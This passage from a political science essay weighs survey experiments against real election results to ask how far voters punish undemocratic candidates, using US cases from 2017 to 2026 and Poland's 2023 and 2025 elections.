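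The people who failed the test may be more supportive of violence than the rest, and researchers can't easily measure the views of people who don't read the questions. Westwood and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If at most 20% of careless respondents truly support the killing, support in the whole sample is at most about 7%. If as many as 100% of them could support it, the upper limit for the whole sample rises to 25%. The low estimates therefore depend on the fairly safe assumption that careless respondents are not vastly more supportive of violence than careful ones.

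Later work supports this. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey in which an AI system asked people follow-up questions about their answers. Far fewer endorsed political violence than in recent polls, one of which found that 24% thought it was sometimes justified. A large national survey, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, found that most respondents rejected political violence outright and that most of those who endorsed it were unwilling to take part.

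Careless answers can also create false patterns, because a person who ticks boxes at random may appear both aggressive and in favour of violence. Westwood's team found that support for violence was 82 percentage points higher among the most aggressive people than among the least aggressive when they used the older question and included all respondents. The difference fell to 20 points when they used a more precise question and included only attentive respondents.

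In candidate-choice experiments, random answers make the democratic penalty look smaller, because someone who picks at random is as likely to choose the undemocratic candidate as the other one. If 20% of choices are random, a true penalty of 10 points appears as 8. But random answers can't account for how small the penalties are in realistic contests. Even if a quarter of the choices in the 2018 American experiment were random, the measured penalty of 3.5 points would imply a true penalty of only 4.7.

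### How many people endorse violations

*Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly reassuring picture of American opinion. The researchers surveyed 64,000 people between September 2022 and October 2023, and screened out many careless respondents by keeping only the 45,095 who passed a simple attention check. They asked about violations of democratic principles that would help the respondent's own party.

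| Proposal | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The government should be able to censor media that attack the respondent's party more than the other party | 18.5% |
| When one of the party's candidates questions an election result, others in the party should put loyalty to it above election rules and the Constitution | 15.7% |
| The party's officials should sometimes consider ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party's presidents appointed | 12.2% |
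| The party should reduce the number of polling stations in areas that support the other party | 8.4% |

Support for violence ranged from 3% for throwing rocks at the other party's protesters to 1.7% for murder. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most 5.2 points on any question.

Most people who accepted any violation accepted only one, which suggests that few Americans oppose democracy in general. 17.2% of Democrats and 21.6% of Republicans accepted one violation, and about 6% and 9% accepted two. Still, nearly a quarter of Democrats and three in ten Republicans accepted at least one violation by their own party. The researchers counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed as not supporting a violation. That is a sensible way to count supporters, but some of these people may have been indifferent rather than opposed.

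Results also depend on the choice of questions. Holliday and colleagues left a question about presidents bypassing Congress with executive orders out of their main results because they considered it a minor violation. Littvay and colleagues included such orders and found average support of about a third in both parties, although it shifted when the presidency changed hands. Holliday's team found stable opinions, but only over about a year, all of it under Joe Biden. The Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report* found no movement around the 2024 election, though an election campaign is a weaker test than several years under a president of the other party.

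These results conflict less with the candidate-choice experiments than they seem to. Only 8.4% of people wanted fewer polling stations in the other party's areas. If the other 91.6% had all voted against candidates who proposed this, hardly any such candidate could have won a contest in the 2018 experiment, but the proposal reduced their support by about 14 points at most. Most people dislike the idea, but many dislike the other candidate more. Holliday's team accept this explanation, and argue that Americans need more persuading to consider democracy when they vote than to value it.

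They also argue that politicians who attack elections aren't following their voters' wishes. In January 2021, 66% of House Republicans who voted on certifying the 2020 presidential election supported objections to the result. Only 19.8% of Republicans in the survey put party loyalty above election rules and the Constitution, and people whose representative had voted to overturn the result were no more likely to do so than anyone else.

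This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. A Republican who believed that Democrats had stolen the election could support overturning it and still reject the survey statement, believing that the objections upheld the Constitution. Holliday's team reports that only 44% of Republicans trusted election results in 2022. A question that describes an act as breaking the rules misses people who would support the act because they think the other side broke the rules.

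### What an average penalty can hide

Candidate-choice experiments avoid this problem by describing what a candidate did and leaving respondents to judge it. Researchers usually report an average marginal component effect, which is how much changing one feature of a candidate changes the probability that a respondent chooses that candidate, averaged over respondents, the candidate's other features and the opponents. The democratic penalty is an average of this kind, so a penalty above zero doesn't necessarily mean that most voters prefer the democratic candidate.

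Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces an example from Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik in which three of five voters prefer male candidates, yet men win fewer votes on average. The same can happen with support for democracy. Suppose three voters care mainly about electing Party A and slightly prefer a candidate who would ignore the courts. The other two care mainly about electing a candidate who would obey the courts and slightly prefer Party B. The table shows how many of the five votes each candidate would win against each opponent.

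| Candidate | Against A, ignores courts | Against A, obeys courts | Against B, ignores courts | Against B, obeys courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores courts | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A, obeys courts | 2 | – | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| B, ignores courts | 2 | 0 | – | 3 | 5 |
| B, obeys courts | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 |

When both candidates come from the same party, the one who would ignore the courts wins by three votes to two. But over all the contests, candidates who would ignore the courts win 14 of the 30 votes and those who would obey them win 16. Ignoring the courts therefore has an average effect of −2/30, a penalty of 6.7 points, although three of the five voters mildly approve of it. The two who object affect the average more because, unlike the other three, they will cross party lines over the courts.

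Real voters rarely reward undemocratic behaviour, so the opposite mismatch is a bigger worry. For example, two parties might be equally popular, and every voter might prefer candidates who obey the courts, but never enough to vote for the other party. A candidate who would ignore the courts would then drop from an expected 50% of the vote to nothing in a contest within one party, but lose no votes in a contest between the parties. The average penalty would be 25 points if half the contests were within a party and zero if none were, even though voters unanimously prefer candidates who obey the courts in both cases.

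The result depends on which contests the researchers include, as in Graham and Svolik's experiment. Imai warns against making every combination of features equally likely without a good reason.

According to Imai, the critics of this measure and its defenders (Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto) agree on what it calculates but disagree about whether it is useful for studying elections. The defenders point out that it gives the average difference in a candidate's share of the vote. A politician who wants to know how much of the vote they would lose by attacking the courts needs this figure, and for that purpose strong preferences should count for more than weak ones. Someone who wants to know how many citizens object to the attack needs a different measure.

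### Comparing surveys with real decisions

Even the right average is of little use if people act differently outside surveys. The best test of this comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Each voter received a leaflet with a short description of the applicant, including age, education and country of origin, and then voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) treated these referendums as close to a ready-made experiment, because they knew what voters had read about each applicant.

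The referendums ended in 2003. In 2014, the researchers showed 1,979 citizens of those municipalities invented applicants with the same kinds of features. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to face rejection than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Respondents who saw two applicants side by side, and could accept or reject each, treated applicants from these countries almost the same way as the real voters had. Across all 21 effects compared, the survey estimates differed from the real ones by 2 points on average and by 9 at most.

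Some versions of the survey were less accurate. When respondents had to choose one of the two applicants, as people do in most candidate-choice experiments, the average error rose to 4 points and the largest to 21. This version was much less accurate among students and staff at a Zurich university, who showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. Many studies of undemocratic candidates use online panels. These resemble the electorate more closely than a university's students and staff do, but the Swiss researchers drew their main sample at random from the voting-age population and recruited people by telephone.

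The survey was also much better at showing what made an applicant less popular than at predicting how many would be rejected. Using answers from the most accurate version of the survey, Hainmueller and colleagues predicted that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. Similarly, a candidate-choice experiment may measure a democratic penalty reasonably well without showing how many votes a real candidate would get.

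A German study was less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded who was invited to an interview or test. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to assess nearly identical applicants in a survey. The applicants varied in ethnic background and in whether they had dropped out of university. The survey results did not closely match the employers' earlier behaviour, even on the less sensitive subject of dropping out. Excluding respondents who made little effort or tended to give socially approved answers did not improve the match.

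The German study has the advantage of testing the same employers twice, although only 16% of them completed the survey. The Swiss study is closer to an election, since people voted secretly on strangers they knew from a short description. There is also a theoretical reason to expect surveys to predict votes better than some other behaviour. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that intentions may match behaviour more closely when acting on them involves little personal risk, and a secret vote in a democracy involves almost none. But neither the German nor the Swiss study tested whether people abandon their own party's candidate.

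### What an invented candidate leaves out

Swiss voters received the facts about an applicant on a leaflet, just as respondents in an experiment see a candidate's record in a table. Voters in ordinary elections have to come across a violation, recognise it as one and believe it happened. The candidate will probably deny it. A friendly television channel may ignore the removal of independent judges or describe it as a reform of corrupt courts.

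These obstacles could remove most of a penalty. Suppose a candidate loses 10 points for a violation when every voter knows about it and believes it. If only 40% hear about it, and half of those accept the candidate's denial, only 20% of voters both know about the violation and believe it. The penalty falls to 2 points if these voters are otherwise like everyone else. They may not be, because people who follow politics closely are often the most loyal to a party, and the candidate's own supporters are the most likely to believe the denial.

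Real campaigns can also make a violation harder to ignore. In an experiment, a respondent spends a few seconds reading one line about it in a table, while in an election, opponents may advertise it for months and a court may condemn it. But a familiar candidate may have personal supporters who would forgive things they would not forgive in a stranger. An experiment that presents the violation as a plain fact could therefore overstate or understate the penalty in a real election.

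The invented candidates in surveys also don't have to win a primary, where their own party's voters might have rejected them. Holliday's team found that people who resemble typical Republican primary voters (older, more conservative and more attentive to politics) were generally less likely than others to put party loyalty above election rules. Yet many Republicans who denied the 2020 result have won nominations, perhaps because primary voters believed them or liked them for other reasons. Real election results reflect all these influences at once, which makes it harder to tell how much any single violation hurt a candidate.

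### Choosing a society instead of a candidate

People seem far more attached to democracy when they choose between whole societies. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Respondents saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in whether they had free elections, whether they had public health insurance, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, how unequal and rich they were, and how much the respondent would earn.

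Free elections made French and Brazilian respondents about 40 percentage points more likely to choose a society, and Americans more than 50 points. The researchers also used the ratings to estimate how much extra income people would need before giving up each feature. The table shows these amounts as a percentage of the country's average income.

| Feature given up | Brazil | France | United States |
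|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| A society in which effort matters more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |

They got these figures by dividing the effect of each feature by the effect of income. For example, if free elections added 2 points to a society's rating and extra income equal to the average added 1, the price of elections would be 200% of average income. But incomes in the survey ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so the prices for free elections are about four to five times the largest income difference that respondents saw. Extra money usually matters less to people as they get richer, so the real price could be even higher.

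On the other hand, respondents who want to give a respectable answer can easily tell that they should reject a society with "no free elections". Varying several features at once partly hides a survey's purpose, but Forster and Neugebauer note that respondents tend to pay extra attention to the sensitive feature. The income that respondents turned down was also hypothetical.

The researchers estimated that about three-quarters of respondents would prefer a society with free elections to an otherwise identical one without them. They described roughly a fifth of respondents as a non-democratic minority, most of them only weakly opposed to elections. Some of these people may just have been careless, as each person's estimate rests on only 14 ratings, few enough that some hasty answers could make a mild supporter of democracy look like an opponent. Support for elections also had limits, since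 a slight majority of French respondents would give them up for a society with public health insurance and advancement by effort if the democratic alternative had neither.

Adserà and colleagues think their results cast doubt on the usual account of democratic backsliding, because leaders should struggle to keep their voters while destroying something those voters value so highly. But they acknowledge that candidate-choice experiments have mostly tested minor and sometimes ambiguous violations, and conclude that people become less tolerant as violations become more serious. Their results are compatible with those of candidate-choice experiments if leaders weaken democracy in steps that each look minor.

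Choosing a candidate also involves risk, whereas the outcomes in the imaginary societies were certain. Suppose a voter values free elections at 200% of average income and believes that a candidate's attack on the courts raises the chance of losing them by 2 percentage points. The expected loss is 2% of 200%, or 4% of average income. If the voter values the candidate's policies over the rival's by 5% of average income, the voter will accept the risk, and might do so again at the next election. After ten elections that each carry this risk, the chance that free elections have ended is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

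The voter might also have misjudged the risk. If each attack raises the chance of losing free elections by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 20% of average income, four times what the voter gains from the candidate's policies. The chance of losing free elections within ten elections is then about 65%. The survey of imaginary societies could not detect this mistake, because respondents knew for certain which societies had free elections.

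## American elections after norm violations, 2017 to 2026

In May 2017, an election for Montana's only seat in the US House of Representatives gave voters a choice much like those in the surveys. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian* who kept asking about health care. The attack dominated the news that evening, and the next morning the state's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements of Gianforte. He still beat the Democrat, Rob Quist, by 50.2% to 44.1%.

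Gianforte's lead was less than half of what the previous Republican, Ryan Zinke, had six months earlier, according to PBS's *3 factors helped decide wild card Montana election*. The smaller lead doesn't show how much the assault hurt Gianforte, because Zinke, unlike him, was a sitting congressman, and because most Montanans had already voted when it happened.

### Votes cast before and after the assault

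Absentee voters cast 73.1% of the ballots in the special election. Officials had received 92.5% of those ballots before the assault, so hardly anyone except election-day voters could react to it. Graham and Svolik used this split to estimate the penalty.

They compared how far absentee and election-day voters had each moved since November 2016, a method known as difference-in-differences. A direct comparison of the two groups wouldn't have worked, because they may differ in age, party and much else. The figures in this example are invented.

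| Republican share of the vote | November 2016 | May 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absentee voters | 55% | 50% | −5 |
| Election-day voters | 60% | 51.4% | −8.6 |

Absentee voters moved 5 points away from the Republicans for reasons unrelated to the assault. If election-day voters would have moved just as far without it, the assault accounts for the remaining 3.6 points of their shift.

Graham and Svolik's estimate of Gianforte's loss was also 3.6 points of the vote for the two main parties. It comes from 87 precincts in five counties, the only ones of Montana's 56 that they found had counted election-day and absentee ballots separately in both elections. Gianforte lost the most support in politically moderate precincts. The loss was smaller in more Republican precincts, and in some of these election-day voters moved towards him relative to absentee voters. Few of the precincts leaned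 Democratic, so the analysis provides little evidence about places where most people would have opposed him anyway.

The estimate could be biased because absentee voting grew quickly, from 65.4% of ballots in 2016 to 73.1% in 2017, which changed who voted on election day. If the Montanans who switched to absentee ballots were mostly Republicans, the remaining election-day voters would have been less Republican even without the assault, whereas if they were mostly Democrats, the true penalty was larger than 3.6 points. Election-day voters had also seen the last weeks of the campaign, which many absentee voters had not, so the estimate would include the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks. Graham and Svolik adjusted for each precinct's average age, share of absentee voters and share of city residents. They also repeated the analysis using only precincts where absentee and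 election-day voting had shifted in parallel between 2014 and 2016, and reached the same conclusions.

The pattern across precincts fits the theory that strong partisans put up with more, but the analysis compares precincts rather than individual voters. Voters in very Republican precincts may not have believed the reporter, or may have thought he provoked Gianforte. It is also debatable whether the assault was undemocratic. Graham and Svolik interpret it as disrespect for a free press, but accept that voters may just have seen a man unfit for office. In their survey, ordinary misconduct such as underpaying tax reduced support for candidates more than undemocratic positions did.

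A rough calculation suggests that Gianforte would probably have won even without early voting, though some observers thought it had saved him. He won 53.2% of the two-party vote. Losing 3.6 points among the 27% who voted on election day lowered his overall share by about 1 point, so without the assault he would have won about 54.2%. If every voter had heard the news first and reacted like the election-day voters, he would have won 50.6%, still just enough for victory. But the estimate isn't precise enough to settle such a close result. LSE Blogs' *Profound partisanship rather than early voting may have guaranteed Greg Gianforte's success* notes that scandals of this kind can shift the margin between candidates by up to about 10 points. A shift that large across the whole electorate would have made him lose by about a point.

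### Republicans who denied the 2020 result

The Montana estimate covers only one candidate on one day. In 2022, dozens of Republicans who had publicly denied that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election ran for statewide office, on the same ballots as many Republicans who had not. *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall, 2024) compares the two groups.

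Malzahn and Hall covered elections for senator, governor, attorney general and secretary of state, the official who runs elections in most states. They combined lists of election deniers from the news organisations FiveThirtyEight and the *Washington Post* and from States United, a group that campaigns on election issues and part-funded the research. This avoided having to decide themselves who counted as a denier. The combined list had 52 names. In their preferred analysis, they compared Republicans running in the same state, so that a denier in Wyoming didn't look popular just because Wyoming is Republican.

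Election deniers won 3.2 percentage points less of the vote than other Republicans. The estimate ranged from 2.0 to 4.5 points depending on the list of deniers and the method, and it was 2.3 points in an earlier version of the study. These figures are all close to the 3.5-point penalty in Graham and Svolik's most realistic survey contests.

The similarity gives some support to the surveys, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The surveys assigned undemocratic positions to invented candidates at random, while real politicians chose whether to deny the election result. Those who denied it may also have been less experienced, more extreme or worse at campaigning, and Malzahn and Hall say that the gap is not the causal effect of denial. The gap could also understate the penalty, because a comparison among Republicans would miss any voters whom Donald Trump's refusal to accept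 defeat put off every Republican.

A gap of 3.2 points can decide a close race. In 20 of the statewide contests, the winner had less than 53% of the two-party vote, so a shift of about that size could have changed the winner. Twenty is only an upper limit on the seats that Republicans lost because of denial, because the loser was not always a Republican, let alone an election denier. Conversely, States United's *Election Denier Penalty Data Dashboard* (2023) estimates that one or two Republicans who had not denied the result won because they avoided the penalty.

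A few seats can still decide who governs. Split Ticket's *The Electoral Impact of Election Denial* (2023) argues that election denial contributed to Republican losses in Senate races in Arizona, Georgia and Nevada. Republicans would have won control of the Senate by closing gaps of three points or less in Georgia and Nevada. Avoiding a 3.2-point penalty would have changed each gap by twice that amount, which was more than enough, though Split Ticket accepts that these candidates had other weaknesses.

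States United found no effect on turnout, which suggests that the votes election deniers lost mostly went to their opponents. If so, some voters defected as Graham and Svolik's model describes. States United campaigns against election deniers, so it has an interest in showing that denial loses elections, but Malzahn and Hall got similar results with lists that States United did not compile.

### Rewards in the House

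Malzahn and Hall found no such gap in elections for the House of Representatives. Their best estimate was zero, and a penalty larger than 0.6 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. Perhaps voters care more about the views of governors and secretaries of state, who help run or certify elections. House districts are also smaller and often much more partisan than states.

Bartels and Carnes (2023), in *House Republicans were rewarded for supporting Donald Trump's 'stop the steal' efforts*, studied how House Republicans' votes in early 2021 related to their later careers. The votes were on whether to accept the electoral votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania, whether to impeach Trump for inciting the attack on the Capitol, and whether to set up a commission to investigate the attack. Members who sided with Trump did no better or worse than other Republicans in contested general elections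 in 2022. But they were less likely to lose a primary or retire, and more likely to face no opponent in November or to run for higher office.

Most of the few Republicans who opposed Trump were not on the ballot in November 2022. Adam Kinzinger retired, and Liz Cheney and Tom Rice lost their primaries. Bartels and Carnes blame "primary voters and the party establishment", including the donors and local officials who can encourage or discourage a challenger. According to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current politics, 127 of the 139 House Republicans who had voted against certifying the 2020 election result ran again, and almost all of them won.

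These findings are compatible with a penalty in statewide races, because a politician has to win both the primary and the general election. Suppose, using invented numbers, that denying the 2020 result raises a Republican's chance of winning the primary from 80% to 95% but makes the general election slightly harder to win.

| | Chance of winning the primary | Chance of then winning in November | Chance of winning both |
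|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seat, accepts the result | 80% | 98% | 78% |
| Safe seat, denies it | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Close seat, accepts the result | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Close seat, denies it | 95% | 40% | 38% |

Denial pays in the safe seat and backfires in the close one, although Republican primary voters want the same thing in both.

It is unclear how much primary voters favoured election denial in 2022. Malzahn and Hall estimated that election deniers running for statewide office did about 2 points better in primaries than other Republicans, but the estimate is so uncertain that they may have done worse. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recounts that Brad Raffensperger, the Georgia secretary of state who had defended the 2020 count, easily beat an election denier in the Republican primary. Cheney and Rice had voted to impeach Trump, the leader of their own party, and their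 voters may have been punishing that disloyalty more than rewarding any view about how votes were counted.

State legislators provide a larger sample. *The Consequences of Elite Action Against Elections* (Porter, Harden and colleagues, 2025) followed 3,115 Republicans who served in state legislatures in 2020 and 2021. About a fifth had acted against the 2020 result, for example by spreading claims of fraud online or signing a letter calling for an audit. These actions had almost no effect on whether the legislators survived their next primary, so primary voters neither punished nor clearly rewarded them.

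The exceptions were 16 legislators who were at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They were about 8 percentage points less likely than similar colleagues to get through their next primary. Porter and colleagues think visibility explains the difference. In January 2021, election denial made up more than 30% of the text of news articles that mentioned these legislators, but very little of the text of articles about legislators who had only posted online or signed letters. One of the 16, Amanda Chase of Virginia, received $24,069 from the party for her 2023 campaign, down from $77,778 in 2019, and lost the primary by 1.7 points.

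Visibility is a plausible explanation, but the 8% estimate covers only 16 people, so it amounts to roughly one extra defeat. Most of it might have disappeared if Chase had won a few hundred more votes. The result for the hundreds of others who acted against the election is more reliable. It is also more worrying, because letters and resolutions from state legislators can do more to change how a state runs its elections than one person's trip to Washington.

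### The 2024 presidential election

Donald Trump, who had tried to overturn his defeat in the 2020 presidential election, won in 2024, beating Kamala Harris by about one and a half points in the national popular vote. His win doesn't by itself show that American voters never punish undemocratic behaviour.

But nobody knows how another Republican would have done against Harris. Prices had risen sharply under Biden, many voters were unhappy about immigration, and Harris had replaced Biden as the candidate only in July. Another Republican might have won by more, which would mean that Trump's conduct lost him votes but not enough to lose the election. But Trump also brought out supporters who might not have voted for anyone else. Malzahn and Hall could compare dozens of Republicans on the same ballots, but a presidential election has only one Republican candidate. Every voter had also known about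 Trump's conduct for years, so no group could serve as a comparison the way Montana's absentee voters did.

If Trump's conduct had lowered his vote share by 3.5 points, a Republican without that record would have won by about 8.5 points, a margin no presidential candidate has had since the 1990s. That seems large for such an evenly divided country, so perhaps the penalty was smaller, or Trump's personal appeal made up for part of it. The election result can't distinguish between these possibilities.

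Exit polls from 2024 are limited evidence of whether voters traded away democratic principles, because voters could mean different things by a threat to democracy. Most told pollsters that American democracy was under threat, and these voters split fairly evenly between Trump and Harris. Those who named democracy as their most important issue mostly voted for Harris. Harris's supporters usually meant the attack on the Capitol and Trump's refusal to accept defeat. Trump's campaign called the Democrats the real danger, citing his criminal prosecutions, attempts to remove him from the ballot in some states, and Harris's nomination without a contested primary.

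A Trump voter who was sincerely worried about democracy could therefore have voted for him because of that worry. Someone who believed Democrats had stolen the 2020 election would have seen Trump as its victim. This looks more like the self-justification that Krishnarajan studied than a knowing trade. But other Trump voters disliked what happened in January 2021 and cared more about prices. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of voter from the election result or from a single question about whether democracy is threatened.

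### The 2026 midterms

Election deniers did badly in November 2026. Voters in 24 states chose the official who runs elections, and only Nebraska elected a candidate widely considered an election denier, according to Election Reformers Network's *2026 Secretary of State Results Reshape Election Oversight Ahead of 2028*, published while two races were undecided. Five more Republican deniers lost races for governor, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Election deniers lose races for governor in key US swing states* (2026).

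The results matter for the 2028 presidential election, whatever caused them. In five of the seven states likely to decide it, a Democrat or someone appointed by Democrats will hold the top election post. Rakich (2026), in *Democrats dominated elections for the offices that will oversee the 2028 election*, notes that these officials maintain the voter rolls and decide how aggressively to remove names from them.

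The results are weaker evidence of a penalty for election denial than those of 2022, though, because Republicans of nearly every kind lost. Democrats even won the secretary of state's office in Ohio and Indiana, where Republicans normally win statewide elections. Many election deniers would have lost in such a year even if voters had never heard of the 2020 dispute. The number who lost also means little unless we know how many ran, and how many of them ran in places where a Republican had a chance.

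In Arizona, for example, the Republican candidate for secretary of state, Alexander Kolodin, had represented people who sued to overturn or invalidate parts of the state's 2020 result. With nearly all votes counted, the Democrat, Adrian Fontes, had 54.9% (Stevenson 2026, *How the Midterms Hurt MAGA's Grip on Swing-State Elections*). If Kolodin lost the same 3.2 points for election denial as the average denier in 2022, Fontes would still have won with 51.7% without that penalty. Kolodin's defeat therefore doesn't show whether denial reduced his vote, or by how much.

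Researchers could learn more by repeating Malzahn and Hall's comparison for 2026. They would compare Kolodin with the other Republicans on Arizona's ballot, and do the same in every state where both election deniers and other Republicans ran. A difference from 2022 would still be hard to interpret. By 2026 the 2020 election was six years in the past and Trump was back in office, so voters may not have seen a candidate as a denier if the candidate had questioned the election in 2020 and then dropped the subject.

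Some commentators already think the movement is fading. Political Wire's *Election Denialism Is All but Dead* (2026) quotes the journalist Quinta Jurecic, who is more cautious than the headline and writes that the claim of fraud "might finally be ebbing". The election itself brought less trouble than officials had prepared for. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, asks whether the courts and the officials' preparations prevented more trouble or the defeat was too big to challenge. If the size of the defeat was the reason, the next close election will be a harder test.

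Republicans' own explanation of their losses may affect whom they nominate more than the actual cause does. The day after the election, an Arizona county official warned fellow Republicans that election denial had to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026). A party that believes denial loses elections has a reason to nominate candidates who don't deny results, even if it lost because voters were unhappy with the government. But the members with the safest seats survived the midterms, and they still have to win a Republican primary in 2028.

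## Elections in Poland, South Korea and Hungary

Governing parties lost power in Poland in 2023, South Korea in 2025 and Hungary in 2026. They had damaged democratic institutions far more than any American state official did by denying the 2020 election result. Vote counts and surveys give some idea of who turned against these parties and why.

### Poland under Law and Justice

Law and Justice won power in 2015 and governed Poland for eight years. *Going in Different Directions* (Haughton, Pomorska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the party replaced judges, weakened the independence of the courts and tilted the media in its favour. More than 3,000 judges got their posts after the party overhauled judicial appointments. Its opponents said it also controlled the constitutional tribunal, which can strike down laws, but the party denied this.

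Among people who watched Polish public television's news, the share who said it favoured the government rose from 30% in 2012 to 79% in 2023, according to *Electoral motivations*, a bulletin from the Polish polling institute CBOS. But viewers who know that a channel is biased still don't learn what it leaves out. NDI, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, reported that government media gave the opposition no space to reach voters, so opposition members of parliament held meetings at tram stops. In *The Polish election of 2023*, Markowski (2024) calls the election free but unfair.

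*Why did the opposition win the Polish election?* (Szczerbiak, 2023) gives the results of the last two parliamentary elections. The opposition figures here are combined totals for its three main alliances, which reshuffled slightly between the two elections.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law and Justice, share of the vote | 43.6% | 35.4% |
| Law and Justice, seats out of 460 | 235 | 194 |
| Main opposition alliances, share of the vote | 48.6% | 53.7% |
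| Main opposition alliances, seats | 213 | 248 |
| Turnout | 61.7% | 74.4% |

The opposition had already won more votes than Law and Justice in 2019, but Law and Justice kept its majority because the formula for allocating seats favours large parties. Removing it from power therefore took a fairly modest shift in the vote, and most Poles had never voted for it.

### New voters and switchers in Poland

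The exit poll suggests that people who had not voted in 2019 decided the election. Szczerbiak reports that very few voters switched between the two camps. Among those who had not voted in 2019, 64.1% chose the opposition and 15.5% chose Law and Justice. Law and Justice's total fell only from 8 million votes to 7.6 million. Haughton and colleagues conclude that the opposition won mainly by bringing out people who had stayed at home.

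A telephone survey taken just after the election points to a bigger role for switching. According to CBOS's *Polityczne „pochodzenie” elektoratów* (2023) ("The political 'origins' of electorates"), people who had voted for Law and Justice in 2019 made up 5% of the voters of the Civic Coalition (the largest opposition alliance), 10% of those of the centrist Third Way and 3% of those of the New Left. Applied to the official results, these shares come to about 700,000 people. Each switch took a vote from Law and Justice and added one to its opponents, so together they changed the gap by about 1.4 million votes.

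The same survey implies that nearly 2 million people who had not voted in 2019 chose the opposition and just over 1.1 million chose Law and Justice, which changed the gap by only about 800,000 votes. The exit poll's percentages imply a change of about 1.9 million. New voters therefore mattered most according to the exit poll, while switchers mattered most according to the survey.

Neither poll is reliable enough to settle the question. The telephone survey had 1,000 respondents, and its estimate of switching probably comes from two or three dozen of them. People also tend to misremember having voted for the party they now support, which would hide switching in both polls. The small fall in Law and Justice's total may also understate how many voters left the party. CBOS found that only 77% of its 2023 voters remembered supporting it in 2019, and 15% had not voted then. If those figures are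 roughly right, the party lost many more than 400,000 of its old voters and replaced most of them.

Poland's voting system made it easier for voters to leave Law and Justice. Szczerbiak calls the Third Way a "gateway drug" for people who had tired of the party but didn't want to vote for Donald Tusk, the former prime minister who led the Civic Coalition. Unlike a vote for the Liberal Democrats in Frederiksen's English experiment, a vote for the Third Way hurt the governing party about as much as a vote for the Civic Coalition, its main rival, because Polish seats are roughly proportional to votes and the opposition alliances had signalled that they would govern together.

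### Reasons for the Polish vote

Markowski, whose article is subtitled "mobilisation in defence of liberal democracy", argues that the campaign centred on the principles of constitutional democracy rather than ordinary politics. Voter surveys only partly support this. Before the election, 26% of respondents in *Polacy gotowi na zmianę* ("Poles ready for change", Fundacja Batorego, 2023) picked restoring the rule of law, about as many as picked strengthening the army (25%) or improving relations with the European Union (23%).

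After the election, CBOS asked people why they had supported their party. Of those who voted for the Civic Coalition, 80% mentioned its attitude to the European Union and 77% wanted a change of government. The list of possible answers had nothing about courts or democracy, so the survey couldn't have shown that these mattered. The EU was withholding Poland's pandemic recovery money over political interference with judges, so some people may have chosen the answer about Europe because they were concerned about courts or democracy, and others may have chosen it just because they wanted the money.

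In focus groups reported in *Fenomen wyborczej mobilizacji* ("The phenomenon of electoral mobilisation"; Jaworska-Surma, 2024), voters talked mostly about rising prices, the government's arrogance and its disregard for women's rights. The last two overlap with democratic backsliding. For instance, participants complained that public television denied problems they could see for themselves, and they compared it to communist propaganda.

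Poland's abortion ruling shows how an attack on the courts can eventually lose a government votes. In October 2020 the constitutional tribunal banned abortion in cases of severe foetal defects, and large protests followed. Szczerbiak reports that support for Law and Justice fell from 43% that September to 34% in November and never really recovered. The government was also struggling with the pandemic and had angered farmers with an animal-protection law, so the ruling doesn't explain the whole fall. But the party had already been reshaping the courts for five years without a loss on that scale. Many of the protesters were probably angrier about the ban than about how the judges had been appointed.

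Jaworska-Surma also credits nearly 30 non-partisan get-out-the-vote campaigns with helping to produce a late surge in turnout. Based on when respondents said they had decided to vote, turnout would have been about 7 points lower without that surge. Of those who had seen the campaigns, 81% said they voted, compared with 63% of those who had not. The campaigns may well have helped, but these figures don't show by how much, because people who follow politics are more likely to notice such advertising and to vote anyway. The Batory Foundation, which published the report, had also run one of the campaigns.

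### Poland's 2025 presidential election

Less than two years later, Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, won the presidency by 50.89% to 49.11%. Turnout was again very high, at 71.63%, so high turnout does not reliably favour the side that promises to repair democratic institutions. Ptak (2025), in *Poland's presidential election run-off in charts*, reports that 53% of voters under 40 chose Nawrocki. In 2020, 64% of that age group had backed Rafał Trzaskowski, who lost both elections.

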